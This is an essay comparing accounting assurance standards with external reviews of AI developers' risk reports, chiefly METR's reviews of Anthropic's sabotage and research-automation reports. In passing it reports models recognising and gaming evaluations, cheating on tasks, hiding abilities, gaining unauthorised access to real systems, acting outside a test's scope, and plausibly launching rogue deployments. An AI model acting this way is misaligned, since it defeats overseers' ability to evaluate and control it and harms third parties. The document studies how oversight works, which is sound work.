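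A model's ability to recognise a test is a more serious problem when the test measures how the model tends to behave. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) describes AI systems as typically aware of being tested and able to choose to behave better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. An accountant in the evaluator's position would disclaim a conclusion. If the running example were a test of deception instead of biology, the reviewer would often have to do the same without good evidence from outside the test. Some developers collect such evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers monitoring during training and deployment as well as fixed tests.

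#### The level for the ability claim

Limited assurance is defensible for the biology test if the reviewer has done more than read the records. It would be hard to justify without new runs at higher token limits, a serious attempt by a specialist to get a higher score, and a comparison of results with and without signs that the model is being tested.

 A clean conclusion that lacked any of these would rest mainly on the developer's own choices. With them, the conclusion could read:

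> Our work included attempts by an independent specialist to raise the score. Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the tasks and elicitation were inadequate to show whether the attacker described in the published protocol could get the model to a score of 50%.

### Is the model safe to release?

The safety claim is a forecast because it depends on what thousands or millions of people will do with the model, and no record of that exists yet. Accountants face a similar problem when they report on companies' financial forecasts, and they have a standard for it, ISAE 3400 (reproduced in the IAASB's *2021 Handbook Volume 2*).

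Suppose a company forecasts a profit of $10 million next year, on the assumption that sales will grow by 5%. Under ISAE 3400, the auditor treats the forecast in three parts:

- **The assumptions.** The auditor looks at the evidence for 5% growth and reports whether anything has come to their attention that suggests it is not a reasonable basis for the forecast.
- **The calculation.** The auditor gives a positive opinion on whether the company properly prepared the forecast from its assumptions.
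- **The outcome.** The auditor gives no opinion on whether the company will make $10 million, and warns that the actual result is likely to differ.

The conclusion on the assumptions is weaker because evidence about the future is speculative. If the assumptions are clearly unrealistic, the auditor must refuse the work or withdraw. If an assumption turns out not to provide a reasonable basis, the auditor should give an adverse opinion or withdraw.

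The developer's release decision has the same structure. Its assumptions might be that an attacker could not get the model much above 31%, that a model below 50% gives little real help with a pathogen, that the safeguards will block most misuse, and that nobody will steal the model. The calculation is the developer's release policy, which might permit release if the score is below 50% and the safeguards pass their own tests. The outcome is whether anyone uses the model to cause serious harm.

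The biology test provides evidence for only one of these assumptions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version also miss risks from a company's internal use of a model before release, and risks that depend on its monitoring and procedures. The reviewer would have to examine all of this before concluding anything about the assumptions. If they had, the report could read:

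> Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the assumptions in the developer's release statement do not provide a reasonable basis for its decision. In our opinion, the decision follows from those assumptions under the developer's published release policy. We express no conclusion on whether the model is safe. Events may differ from the assumptions, and the resulting harm could be severe.

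ISAE 3400 applies only to financial information, so it is a precedent for AI, not a rule. The comparison also makes AI developers' safety forecasts look somewhat easier to check than they are. A company's profit forecast can be compared with its actual profit within a year, and under the standard, auditors consider how accurate the company's earlier forecasts were. A safety forecast may never get such a clear result, because a year without a known attack could mean that the model was harmless, that the safeguards worked or that nobody tried.

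### Are these levels too high or too low?

Even the execution and score claims can bear reasonable assurance only if the developer's records are well protected, because the developer controls the logs and the launch system and employs most of the witnesses. Much of the evidence for company accounts also comes from the company, but auditors can check with its bank, and they have decades of experience of where companies hide things. If an AI developer rents its computers, a reviewer can ask the cloud provider for the bills. If the developer owns its data centres, there may be no outside record.

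The sceptic's case against limited assurance is stronger for the ability claim. A wrong conclusion about biological weapons could do so much harm that, under ISAE 3000, only reasonable assurance would be meaningful. If the reviewer cannot obtain reasonable assurance, they should not give a conclusion on ability.

The strength of this argument depends on how far the score is below the threshold. At 47%, a slightly better prompt could push the model over the threshold, so a statement that nothing had come to the reviewer's attention would be of little use to readers. At 31%, after a specialist has spent several weeks trying to raise the score and added no more than a few points, the same statement is useful. Other protections for the public also matter, so a reviewer should be much more reluctant to give limited assurance if the developer plans to release the model without safeguards because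 of its low score.

Developers might object that the levels are too low, since ISAE 3400 itself allows a positive opinion on assumptions if the auditor is sufficiently satisfied. They could also argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, presents tests of the reasoning skills that a model seems to need for scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It argues that a model that fails these tests is very unlikely to scheme successfully.

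By the same reasoning, a model that could pass only 2% of some basic tasks required in any pathogen project probably could not help with the rest of the project. If its score stayed flat when the token limit rose a hundredfold and specialists could not improve it, a reviewer might defend reasonable assurance on the ability claim. This is the exception the table allows, and it requires confidence that the basic tasks are necessary and that the model did not fail them on purpose. The second condition is hard to establish for scheming, since a model with enough stealth to scheme might also have enough to hide that ability.

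Sustainability reports provide another argument for higher levels. In one sample report in the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Supplemental Guidance* (2025), the practitioner gives reasonable assurance on an invented company's climate disclosures, including forward-looking information about its strategy. But the opinion is that the company has presented the information fairly under a recognised reporting standard, and the practitioner warns in a separate section that the forecasts rest on hypothetical assumptions about events that may not happen. With a comparable reporting standard for AI, a reviewer could give reasonable assurance that a developer had fairly presented its elicitation and the uncertainty about it, but this would not give readers reasonable assurance about the AI's ability itself.

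A developer could also replace the claim "the model is safe" with "we followed our release policy". A reviewer can give reasonable assurance on the second claim, much as auditors report on whether large online platforms in the EU have met their legal duties. The check is worthwhile, but a developer with a lax policy would pass it easily.

### Different levels in one report

ISAE 3000 allows separate conclusions at different levels, so the reviewer does not have to choose one level for all five claims. The same sample report from the IAASB shows how to set them out. Its title includes the words "reasonable and limited assurance". The opinion on the climate disclosures and the limited assurance conclusion on the company's other disclosures have separate headings. The opinion gives the pages it covers, and the conclusion covers the rest of the sustainability report. The warning that limited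 assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance comes directly afterwards.

A report on the biology test could use the same layout, with positive opinions on execution and the score, followed by limited assurance conclusions on omissions and ability. The statement on safety needs its own section because it combines both forms and expressly gives no conclusion on the outcome. The report should name any claim the reviewer did not examine and state that it is outside the engagement.

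The five conclusions are separate, but a problem with one can affect the others. If the reviewer discovers 400 runs that the developer left out, the execution claim is wrong. The score of the 1,000 recorded runs may still be exactly 31%, but a clean opinion on it would mislead readers unless the reviewer disclosed the missing runs alongside it. The reviewer would also need to do new work on the ability conclusion, since the missing runs might include the model's best results.

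A reader who relies on all the claims together can be no more confident in the combination than in the least certain claim. If the score is 99% likely to be right and the test is 70% likely to have revealed the model's ability, the chance that both are true is at most 70%, however much more work goes into the score.

If the developer made the 1,000 runs as described and counted them correctly, that will still be true in five years, but the conclusion on ability could be out of date within weeks if someone publishes a better way to prompt the model. Under ISAE 3000, the reviewer has no duty to keep testing after the date of the report, but must respond appropriately if it learns of facts that might have changed the report. The reviewer should therefore date the conclusion on ability prominently and list the elicitation methods it covers. The developer could agree to commission a new review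 if anyone gets the model to score above a stated threshold, say 40%.

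## What reviewers of AI developers have written so far

Since October 2025, METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In a risk report, the company argues that its models pose little danger, so the central claim is about safety, not a test score such as the 31%. METR reads confidential material, examines the argument and publishes whether it agrees. It does not present the reviews as assurance engagements or state a level of assurance. But readers use them like attestations, to decide whether to believe a claim when part of the evidence is secret, so it is fair to ask which level the wording suggests and which level the work would support.

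### The pilot review of October 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the sabotage risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage risk here means the risk that a misaligned model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for possible future duties under Anthropic's safety policy, and the company released it with two reviews, one internal and one by METR.

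The outside review took about ten weeks, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and sample data from Anthropic's alignment assessments, which look for harmful goals and conduct. It also saw the evidence Anthropic had used to place Claude Opus 4 below one of its capability thresholds.

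METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions, asking it to confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that METR had received everything researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the model might be. The checklist has much the same purpose as the signed letter in an assurance engagement. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. It had used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, of METR, listed details of that checklist among the redactions to the GPT-5 report and wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

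METR arranged to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between the answers and that employee's beliefs.

In at least one case, asking for details brought out evidence that a reviewer would have missed by simply accepting the checklist. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning (such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing). When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

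Other answers were harder to check. METR considered only two sets of redactions material to its assessment. They concerned the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR wrote that it could not directly verify the computing estimates, so readers are relying on Anthropic's word on a point that mattered to the conclusion.

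METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it rated and mostly agreed with the other two. It agreed in its summary that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was "low", and later in the document that the risk from internal use of Opus 4 was "very low". Neither term has a number attached. Both statements are positive opinions, which accountants give only for reasonable assurance, but METR's work was mostly reading and asking questions, which is closer to limited assurance. METR briefly considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems with its own data, but decided after consulting the company's researchers that the results would probably not be useful. A reviewer who relied on those systems for reasonable assurance would have had to find a way to test them.

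### The Claude Opus 4.6 review

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. The February version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the draft that Anthropic supplied on 11 February 2026, and the March version covers a revision from 3 March.

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version, and a draft of an internal review. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, some of which led to several rounds of messages. It sent Anthropic a first draft of its review on 25 February. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones in response. In the February draft, METR "mostly" agreed that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, and in March it agreed without that qualifier.

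Correcting a claim during a review is normal in accounting too. METR went further than accountants usually do by publishing both versions, so readers can see what Anthropic had to fix. When METR (2026) published them, it expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the 3 March draft, and promised a further review if any changes materially affected its opinions. The March conclusion therefore covered a text that the public could not yet read. In the biology example, the reviewer would do better to wait until the developer had settled the exact statement about the 31%.

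#### How METR judged the redactions

METR judged Anthropic's five redactions on four criteria:

- the general nature and scope of the redactions
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether any redaction was material to METR's disagreements with the report

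Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found no intellectual property in one of these, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had justified the fifth on grounds of public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought that disclosing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions.

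This comes close to the omissions claim from the biology example, that nothing withheld would change the conclusion. But METR's test of materiality is narrower than an accountant's. METR counts a redaction as material if it bears on a point where METR disagrees with Anthropic, while an accountant would count it as material if it could change a reader's decision. A redacted passage that supported a point of agreement could be immaterial by METR's test and still matter a great deal to readers. METR also did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the other information it shared privately out of the report, so its judgement covers only the five marked redactions.

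Some of that private information changed METR's ratings. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed for 4% of them. Anthropic's staff had looked at those environments and found nothing that seemed more worrying than the rest. Because of this and other details, METR downgraded a significant objection to a minor one. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's performance. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments, which an accountant would call a higher estimate of control risk.

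#### A positive headline and an uncertain claim

METR rated 15 claims on whether the information was adequate, whether the analysis was rigorous and whether METR agreed. "Agree" means that METR believes the claim has strong support, in Anthropic's report or elsewhere. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim or part of it, but does not affect the report's key conclusion. METR found significant issues with the rigour of the analysis for seven claims. It did not use its "critical" rating, which is for issues serious enough to make it significantly disagree with the key conclusion.

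Anthropic's case rests on four general claims, and METR considered the information on all of them adequate.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Its training was unlikely to give it dangerous, coherent goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
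| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult, given the safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |

The second claim is itself in the negative form, since Anthropic looked for dangerous goals and reports finding none. METR agrees that Anthropic found none, but is uncertain whether the assessment would have detected them. It expected models to recognise that the test scenarios were artificial, and pointed to low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in identical ways.

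METR nevertheless agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by misaligned actions of Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible". It adds that it is more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability.

Public use is fairly good evidence about what a model can do, because so many people try to get the most out of it. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model has hidden goals. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the model had dangerous hidden goals, and that a model with such goals had a 10% chance of causing a visible incident in its first weeks. By the Bayes formula used earlier, seeing no incident in those weeks would lower the 5% only to about 4.5%. Readers can also see for themselves that there was no incident, and a reviewer who reports before release doesn't have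 this evidence.

Incidents can also go undetected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, in January 2026, a misconfiguration had connected an early version of Opus 4.6 to the internet, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed this case. The company found the missing transcripts in August only because it was assembling material to share with METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The incident does not contradict METR's remark, which concerned public deployment, but METR wrote its March review five months before Anthropic found the case.

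The headline is worded like a reasonable assurance opinion, but it concerns a forecast about harm, on which a reviewer can give neither reasonable nor limited assurance. The review also lacked criteria for judging the claim. METR itself objected that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would be incompatible with its claim about dangerous goals. Two competent reviewers could therefore read the same evidence and disagree about whether the risk was "very low" without either having made a mistake.

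#### The veto

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and reported no other redactions. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR attributed this right to the pilot stage of the process and wanted to drop it in future.

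Anthropic allowed METR to speak publicly about the review while it was going on. This made the veto less dangerous, because outsiders who knew about the review would have had reason to ask questions if it had never been published.

### Agreement without adequate evidence

METR's May 2026 review covers the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

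Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's most serious objection to the survey, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, is that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. The survey would have given the same result if every respondent had believed the chance was 40%, which few people would call very low.

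The survey had other problems. Its title and introduction told employees that it would help decide whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. Five of the 16 participants initially gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their answers. METR received summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly said this. The accurate count was 15 participants and one missing answer.

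METR found this miscount through private correspondence. Readers of the public report could not have found it, so it is a good example of what confidential access can add. Because Anthropic was expected to correct the text, METR wrote an updated review without the objection, but it recommends the original review.

METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Without that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. An accountant may also use outside evidence to confirm a claim, but the developer still needs a reasonable basis of its own, and according to METR, the published report did not provide one. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's inference that risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. It thought AI could speed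 up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

METR did not review the same February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its agreement does not cover the kind of test in the biology example.

### The Frontier Risk Report

When METR reviews a risk report, it starts from the developer's claim. For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it made the assessment itself, which is closer to a direct engagement than to an attestation. The previous autumn, METR (2025) had set out a plan to assess each company periodically as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public report on the industry.

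Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR gained access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. It reached three conclusions, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises:

- Agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.
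- They could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running against a determined effort by the company to shut it down.
- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

These are positive statements, but they are easier to assess than "very low" risk. METR specified the circumstances it had in mind with the phrase "against an active investigation", and warned in its third conclusion that the second will not hold for long. METR considered its access broad and deep enough to state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

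METR's work was also more extensive. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks, collected reports of past incidents and ran experiments on how misleading a model's written reasoning can be. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's monitoring. This is much closer to the testing of controls that reasonable assurance can require. Some evidence still came from the companies' own statements, such as that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

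METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), confirms that METR also wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control. Readers of the public report learn about the industry but may not be able to tell which company has the weakest controls.

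### Reviews since August 2026

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, as The Next Web reported. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they state at the start that they worked only from the internal version of the report and that their review is relatively lightweight. A limited assurance report needs to describe the reviewer's work this plainly, because readers otherwise tend to assume that an outside reviewer has seen everything.

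METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the biology example, this would be like agreeing that the model is probably harmless while suspecting that its true score is above 50%. The finding of low risk may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to worry, but a regulator who wants to know whether the company follows its own rules needs the finding about the threshold.

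On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) later condensed the "heavily redacted" study into a claim that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

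Heavy redaction does not by itself lower the level of assurance, since the reviewer saw the evidence. Readers of company accounts can trust an auditor's reading of an invoice without seeing it, because most auditors would read it the same way. But when the evidence supports several readings, the conclusion depends more on the reviewer's judgement, and readers have less to check that judgement against.

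Government institutes have also published on non-public material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside a report by AISI. Both concern a test in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI ran the test, so its report is an evaluator's account of its own work and not an attestation. METR has also published a brief independent investigation of how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

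The August risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews part of the risk assessment, according to Anthropic's contents list. Because Anthropic made Claude, this review cannot replace an independent one, however good it is.

### What the companies could change

The terms have improved in one respect. METR described a general veto in its reviews of March, May and October 2026, but mentioned only redaction in its summary of the November terms.

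| Review | Company's rights over the text | Effect on the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Check before publication, informally understood to cover only confidential information | None |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redaction and a veto | METR reworded one minor objection |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Redaction and a veto | No redactions |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Redaction and a veto | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
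| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

The review with the most access had the heaviest redactions. A reviewer who sees little has little to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor guide to a company's openness. It matters more whether the redactions affect the conclusion, and in November METR had the right to disclose whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information.

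Because of the veto, readers see only the reviews that Anthropic allowed, which may not be representative. The May review eases this concern somewhat, because it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and Anthropic did not block it.

Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before Anthropic published an update on independent evaluators. They did not have the access described in that update and expected different terms in future. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its right to request an external review of the August report, so that right gave the public no evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi urged the Trust to use it next time. Transluce's right to report which access requests OpenAI declined could reasonably become standard.

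### The wording compared

Some reviews end without an overall conclusion. For example, METR examined the methods OpenAI used to test the open-weight gpt-oss models, and published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. The table compares this kind of summary with the conclusions above, and includes two narrower statements from the longer reports.

| Source | What METR wrote, in substance | Form |
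|---|---|---|
| METR, pilot review | Catastrophic sabotage risk is low | Positive |
| METR, on its employee interview | It noticed no substantial inconsistencies | Negative |
| METR, gpt-oss | Recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up | Findings only |
| METR, Opus 4.6 | Risk is very low but not negligible | Positive |
| METR, automated research, May 2026 | Risk is very low, but the report's evidence does not establish it | Positive, with an adverse finding |
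| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation | Positive |
| METR, on agents' motives | Outside artificial scenarios, it is not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power | Negative |
| METR, automated research, November 2026 | Risk was low, but the models may have crossed the early warning threshold | Positive, with a reservation |

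METR uses the negative form for narrow points where it looked for problems and found none, and the positive form for its broadest conclusions. An accountant would do nearly the reverse. An accountant could give a positive opinion on whether Anthropic counted 16 survey answers correctly, because that can be checked against records, but would give no opinion on the level of catastrophic risk, because that is a forecast.

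METR's practice has a reasonable defence. Its staff are specialists, and readers want to know what they believe after seeing the evidence. "Nothing has come to our attention" would also be a strange headline for a review with pages of objections, and the claim-by-claim ratings are more informative than a single standard sentence. The weakness is that "we agree" can mean that METR checked Anthropic's case and found it sound, or that METR holds the same view for reasons of its own. In May 2026 it was the latter. An accountant reporting the same findings might have written:

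> In our opinion, the evidence in the developer's report does not provide a reasonable basis for its statement that the risk is very low. We give no assurance on the level of risk. Our own view, based on the other evidence listed below, is that the risk is very low.

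## Levels set by law and levels proposed for AI audits

No law specified how sure METR had to be before it published a conclusion, but the European Union requires reasonable assurance from auditors on whether the largest online platforms follow its rules. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used the same phrase when it ordered Facebook to hire an outside assessor for its privacy controls.

### Reasonable assurance under the Digital Services Act

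Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply with the act. Their duties range from acknowledging a user's complaint to assessing the risks their services pose to society. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to have "a high, but not absolute, level of confidence" that they have not missed a misstatement, and does not allow limited assurance.

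The regulation also sets many of the terms that a reviewer of an AI developer has to negotiate. The auditor can request any necessary information at any time, including access to algorithms, test environments, staff and contractors' records. The platform may not influence the auditor's procedures or conclusions. It may redact sensitive information from the published report, but *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that this does not limit what the auditor can examine.

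The auditor gives a separate conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty. The comments may be about the benchmark the platform set for itself, but must not be about compliance. An auditor with reservations about a benchmark can therefore still give a positive conclusion if the platform met it.

#### What the auditors concluded

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counted results by platform, and KPMG (2026) calculated the share of each type of conclusion.

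| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms in scope | 19 | 23, of which 21 published reports |
| Platforms with no negative conclusion | 1 (Wikipedia) | 2 (Stripchat and Snapchat) |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, auditors gave 19 of the 21 platforms a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of conclusions were negative. A single failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If each platform had 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one, about 95% of platforms would fail at least one. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform did. A single verdict on all five claims about the biology test would have the same weakness.

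The fall from 11% to 6% may mean that the platforms improved, but the second round also included four new platforms, and at least one of the original 19 had changed its auditor. KPMG's three shares add up to 100% in each year, so they don't show how often auditors declined to reach a conclusion.

#### What the auditors left out

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, according to Holznagel. Both lists include the protection of minors and the duties to assess and reduce risks to society, which are among the Act's most important provisions.

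EY's reason was that the European Commission was investigating Facebook and might have significant contrary evidence that EY had not seen. EY added that Facebook had cooperated fully. Article 37 requires auditors to explain anything they could not audit, but Holznagel argues that it does not let them skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. EY had a point, since the Commission may well have had documents that EY lacked, but an open investigation is a sign of high inherent risk, and under the audit risk model auditors should do more work when that risk is high. By EY's reasoning, an AI reviewer could decline to conclude on the biology test whenever a government institute was looking into the same model.

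The consulting firm FTI, which audited X, did assess the duties under investigation. It reported seeing no evidence that X's risk assessments were robust and effective. Holznagel considers this audit more ambitious than the others, though he concedes that X may simply have complied less.

The auditors also avoided interpreting the law. Under its agreement with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY does not give opinions on legal interpretation. Where the Act uses a vague word, EY's report quotes the Act and adds Facebook's own definition if there is one. For example, Facebook defines "timely" handling of certain complaints as within 72 hours, so a positive conclusion on that point means that Facebook met its own definition. Publishing the definitions is still useful because outsiders can argue about whether 72 hours is too long. They could scrutinize an AI developer's scoring rule in the same way if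 the developer published it.

Most auditors checked the platform's process when they audited the duty to assess risks. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds that YouTube used to score each risk, but it is unclear from its report whether EY questioned them. If it did not, the equivalent for the biology test would be confirming that the developer had a 50% threshold without asking whether 50% was sensible.

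The largest gap concerns the algorithms that recommend content. EY's report on YouTube states that it gives no assurance of any kind on how the company designs, runs and monitors its algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. The EU had asked for reasonable assurance, and the auditors gave it for documents and procedures but excluded the systems that are hardest to check. If a law required reasonable assurance on AI evaluations, auditors could likewise give it for the developer's documents and exclude the model.

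Some of the auditors' methods would also work poorly for AI. EY checked that Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content by inspecting one submission and confirming that the sender automatically got a receipt. One test can be decent evidence about an ordinary program that does the same thing every time, but a model that misbehaves in 5% of runs would pass a single test 95% of the time.

According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X replaced its critical auditor, FTI, with BDO for the second round of audits instead of carrying out FTI's recommendations. Outsiders could see the switch because platforms have to publish their audit reports within three months of each audit. If an AI developer dropped a critical reviewer after a voluntary engagement, the public might never know.

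### PwC's assessment of Facebook

The FTC's order on Facebook, which became final in 2012, settled charges that the company had misled users about privacy. It required an independent assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to provide reasonable assurance of protecting users' information throughout. The FTC received the assessment, but the public saw only a redacted copy, in 2018.

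In December 2015, well within that period, the *Guardian* reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook users' data that an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had collected through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed the app, but it also collected data on their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Facebook removed the app and asked for the data to be deleted, but did not tell most of the people affected until 2018.

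The FTC's order and accounting standards use "reasonable assurance" to describe different things. In the order, it described the controls, which had to make it reasonably likely, though not certain, that users' information was protected. In accounting standards, it describes how sure the auditor is of the conclusion. PwC's opinion could therefore be wrong, and the controls could fail even if it was right, which makes its conclusion easier to reconcile with the Cambridge Analytica affair.

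The criteria mattered even more, because PwC examined statements by Facebook's management about a programme that Facebook had designed. Until the spring of 2015, Facebook allowed many apps to collect data on users' friends, so Kogan could collect that data without any control failing. After that, the main protection was his agreement to follow Facebook's rules. A control that required every app developer to accept those rules could have worked perfectly even if a developer later broke them.

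Timing is also part of the explanation, because Kogan collected most of the data in 2014, before the assessment period began. Facebook responded to the *Guardian* report during that period, but the redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell how thoroughly PwC examined the company's dealings with app developers.

None of this shows that PwC did enough. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had taken inadequate steps against apps it knew were breaking its rules, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The new order requires assessors to rely mainly on their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing rather than on management's assertions, and it lets the FTC approve or remove the assessor. These changes address the assessor's evidence and independence, which had not been secured by using the term "reasonable assurance".

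An auditor giving a similar opinion on the biology test might conclude that the developer's evaluation controls were effective. If those controls did not include a serious attempt to find better prompts, the opinion could be correct even though the model was able to score 55%.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose levels specifically for companies that develop the most capable AI. Each AI Assurance Level (AAL) sets the depth of access, the length of the engagement and the methods used. The costs below are the paper's estimates, made "with very high uncertainty".

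| Level | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, its written reasoning, and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and test logs, computing records, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
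| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and inspections of facilities at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities and makes some attempts to bypass the safeguards. In the paper's example conclusion, the auditor had access to the system for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-1 audit would miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation reveals, systems the company has not disclosed, and any deliberate concealment. In the running example, an AAL-1 auditor would probably give the model different biology questions and might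 never see the developer's 1,000 logs.

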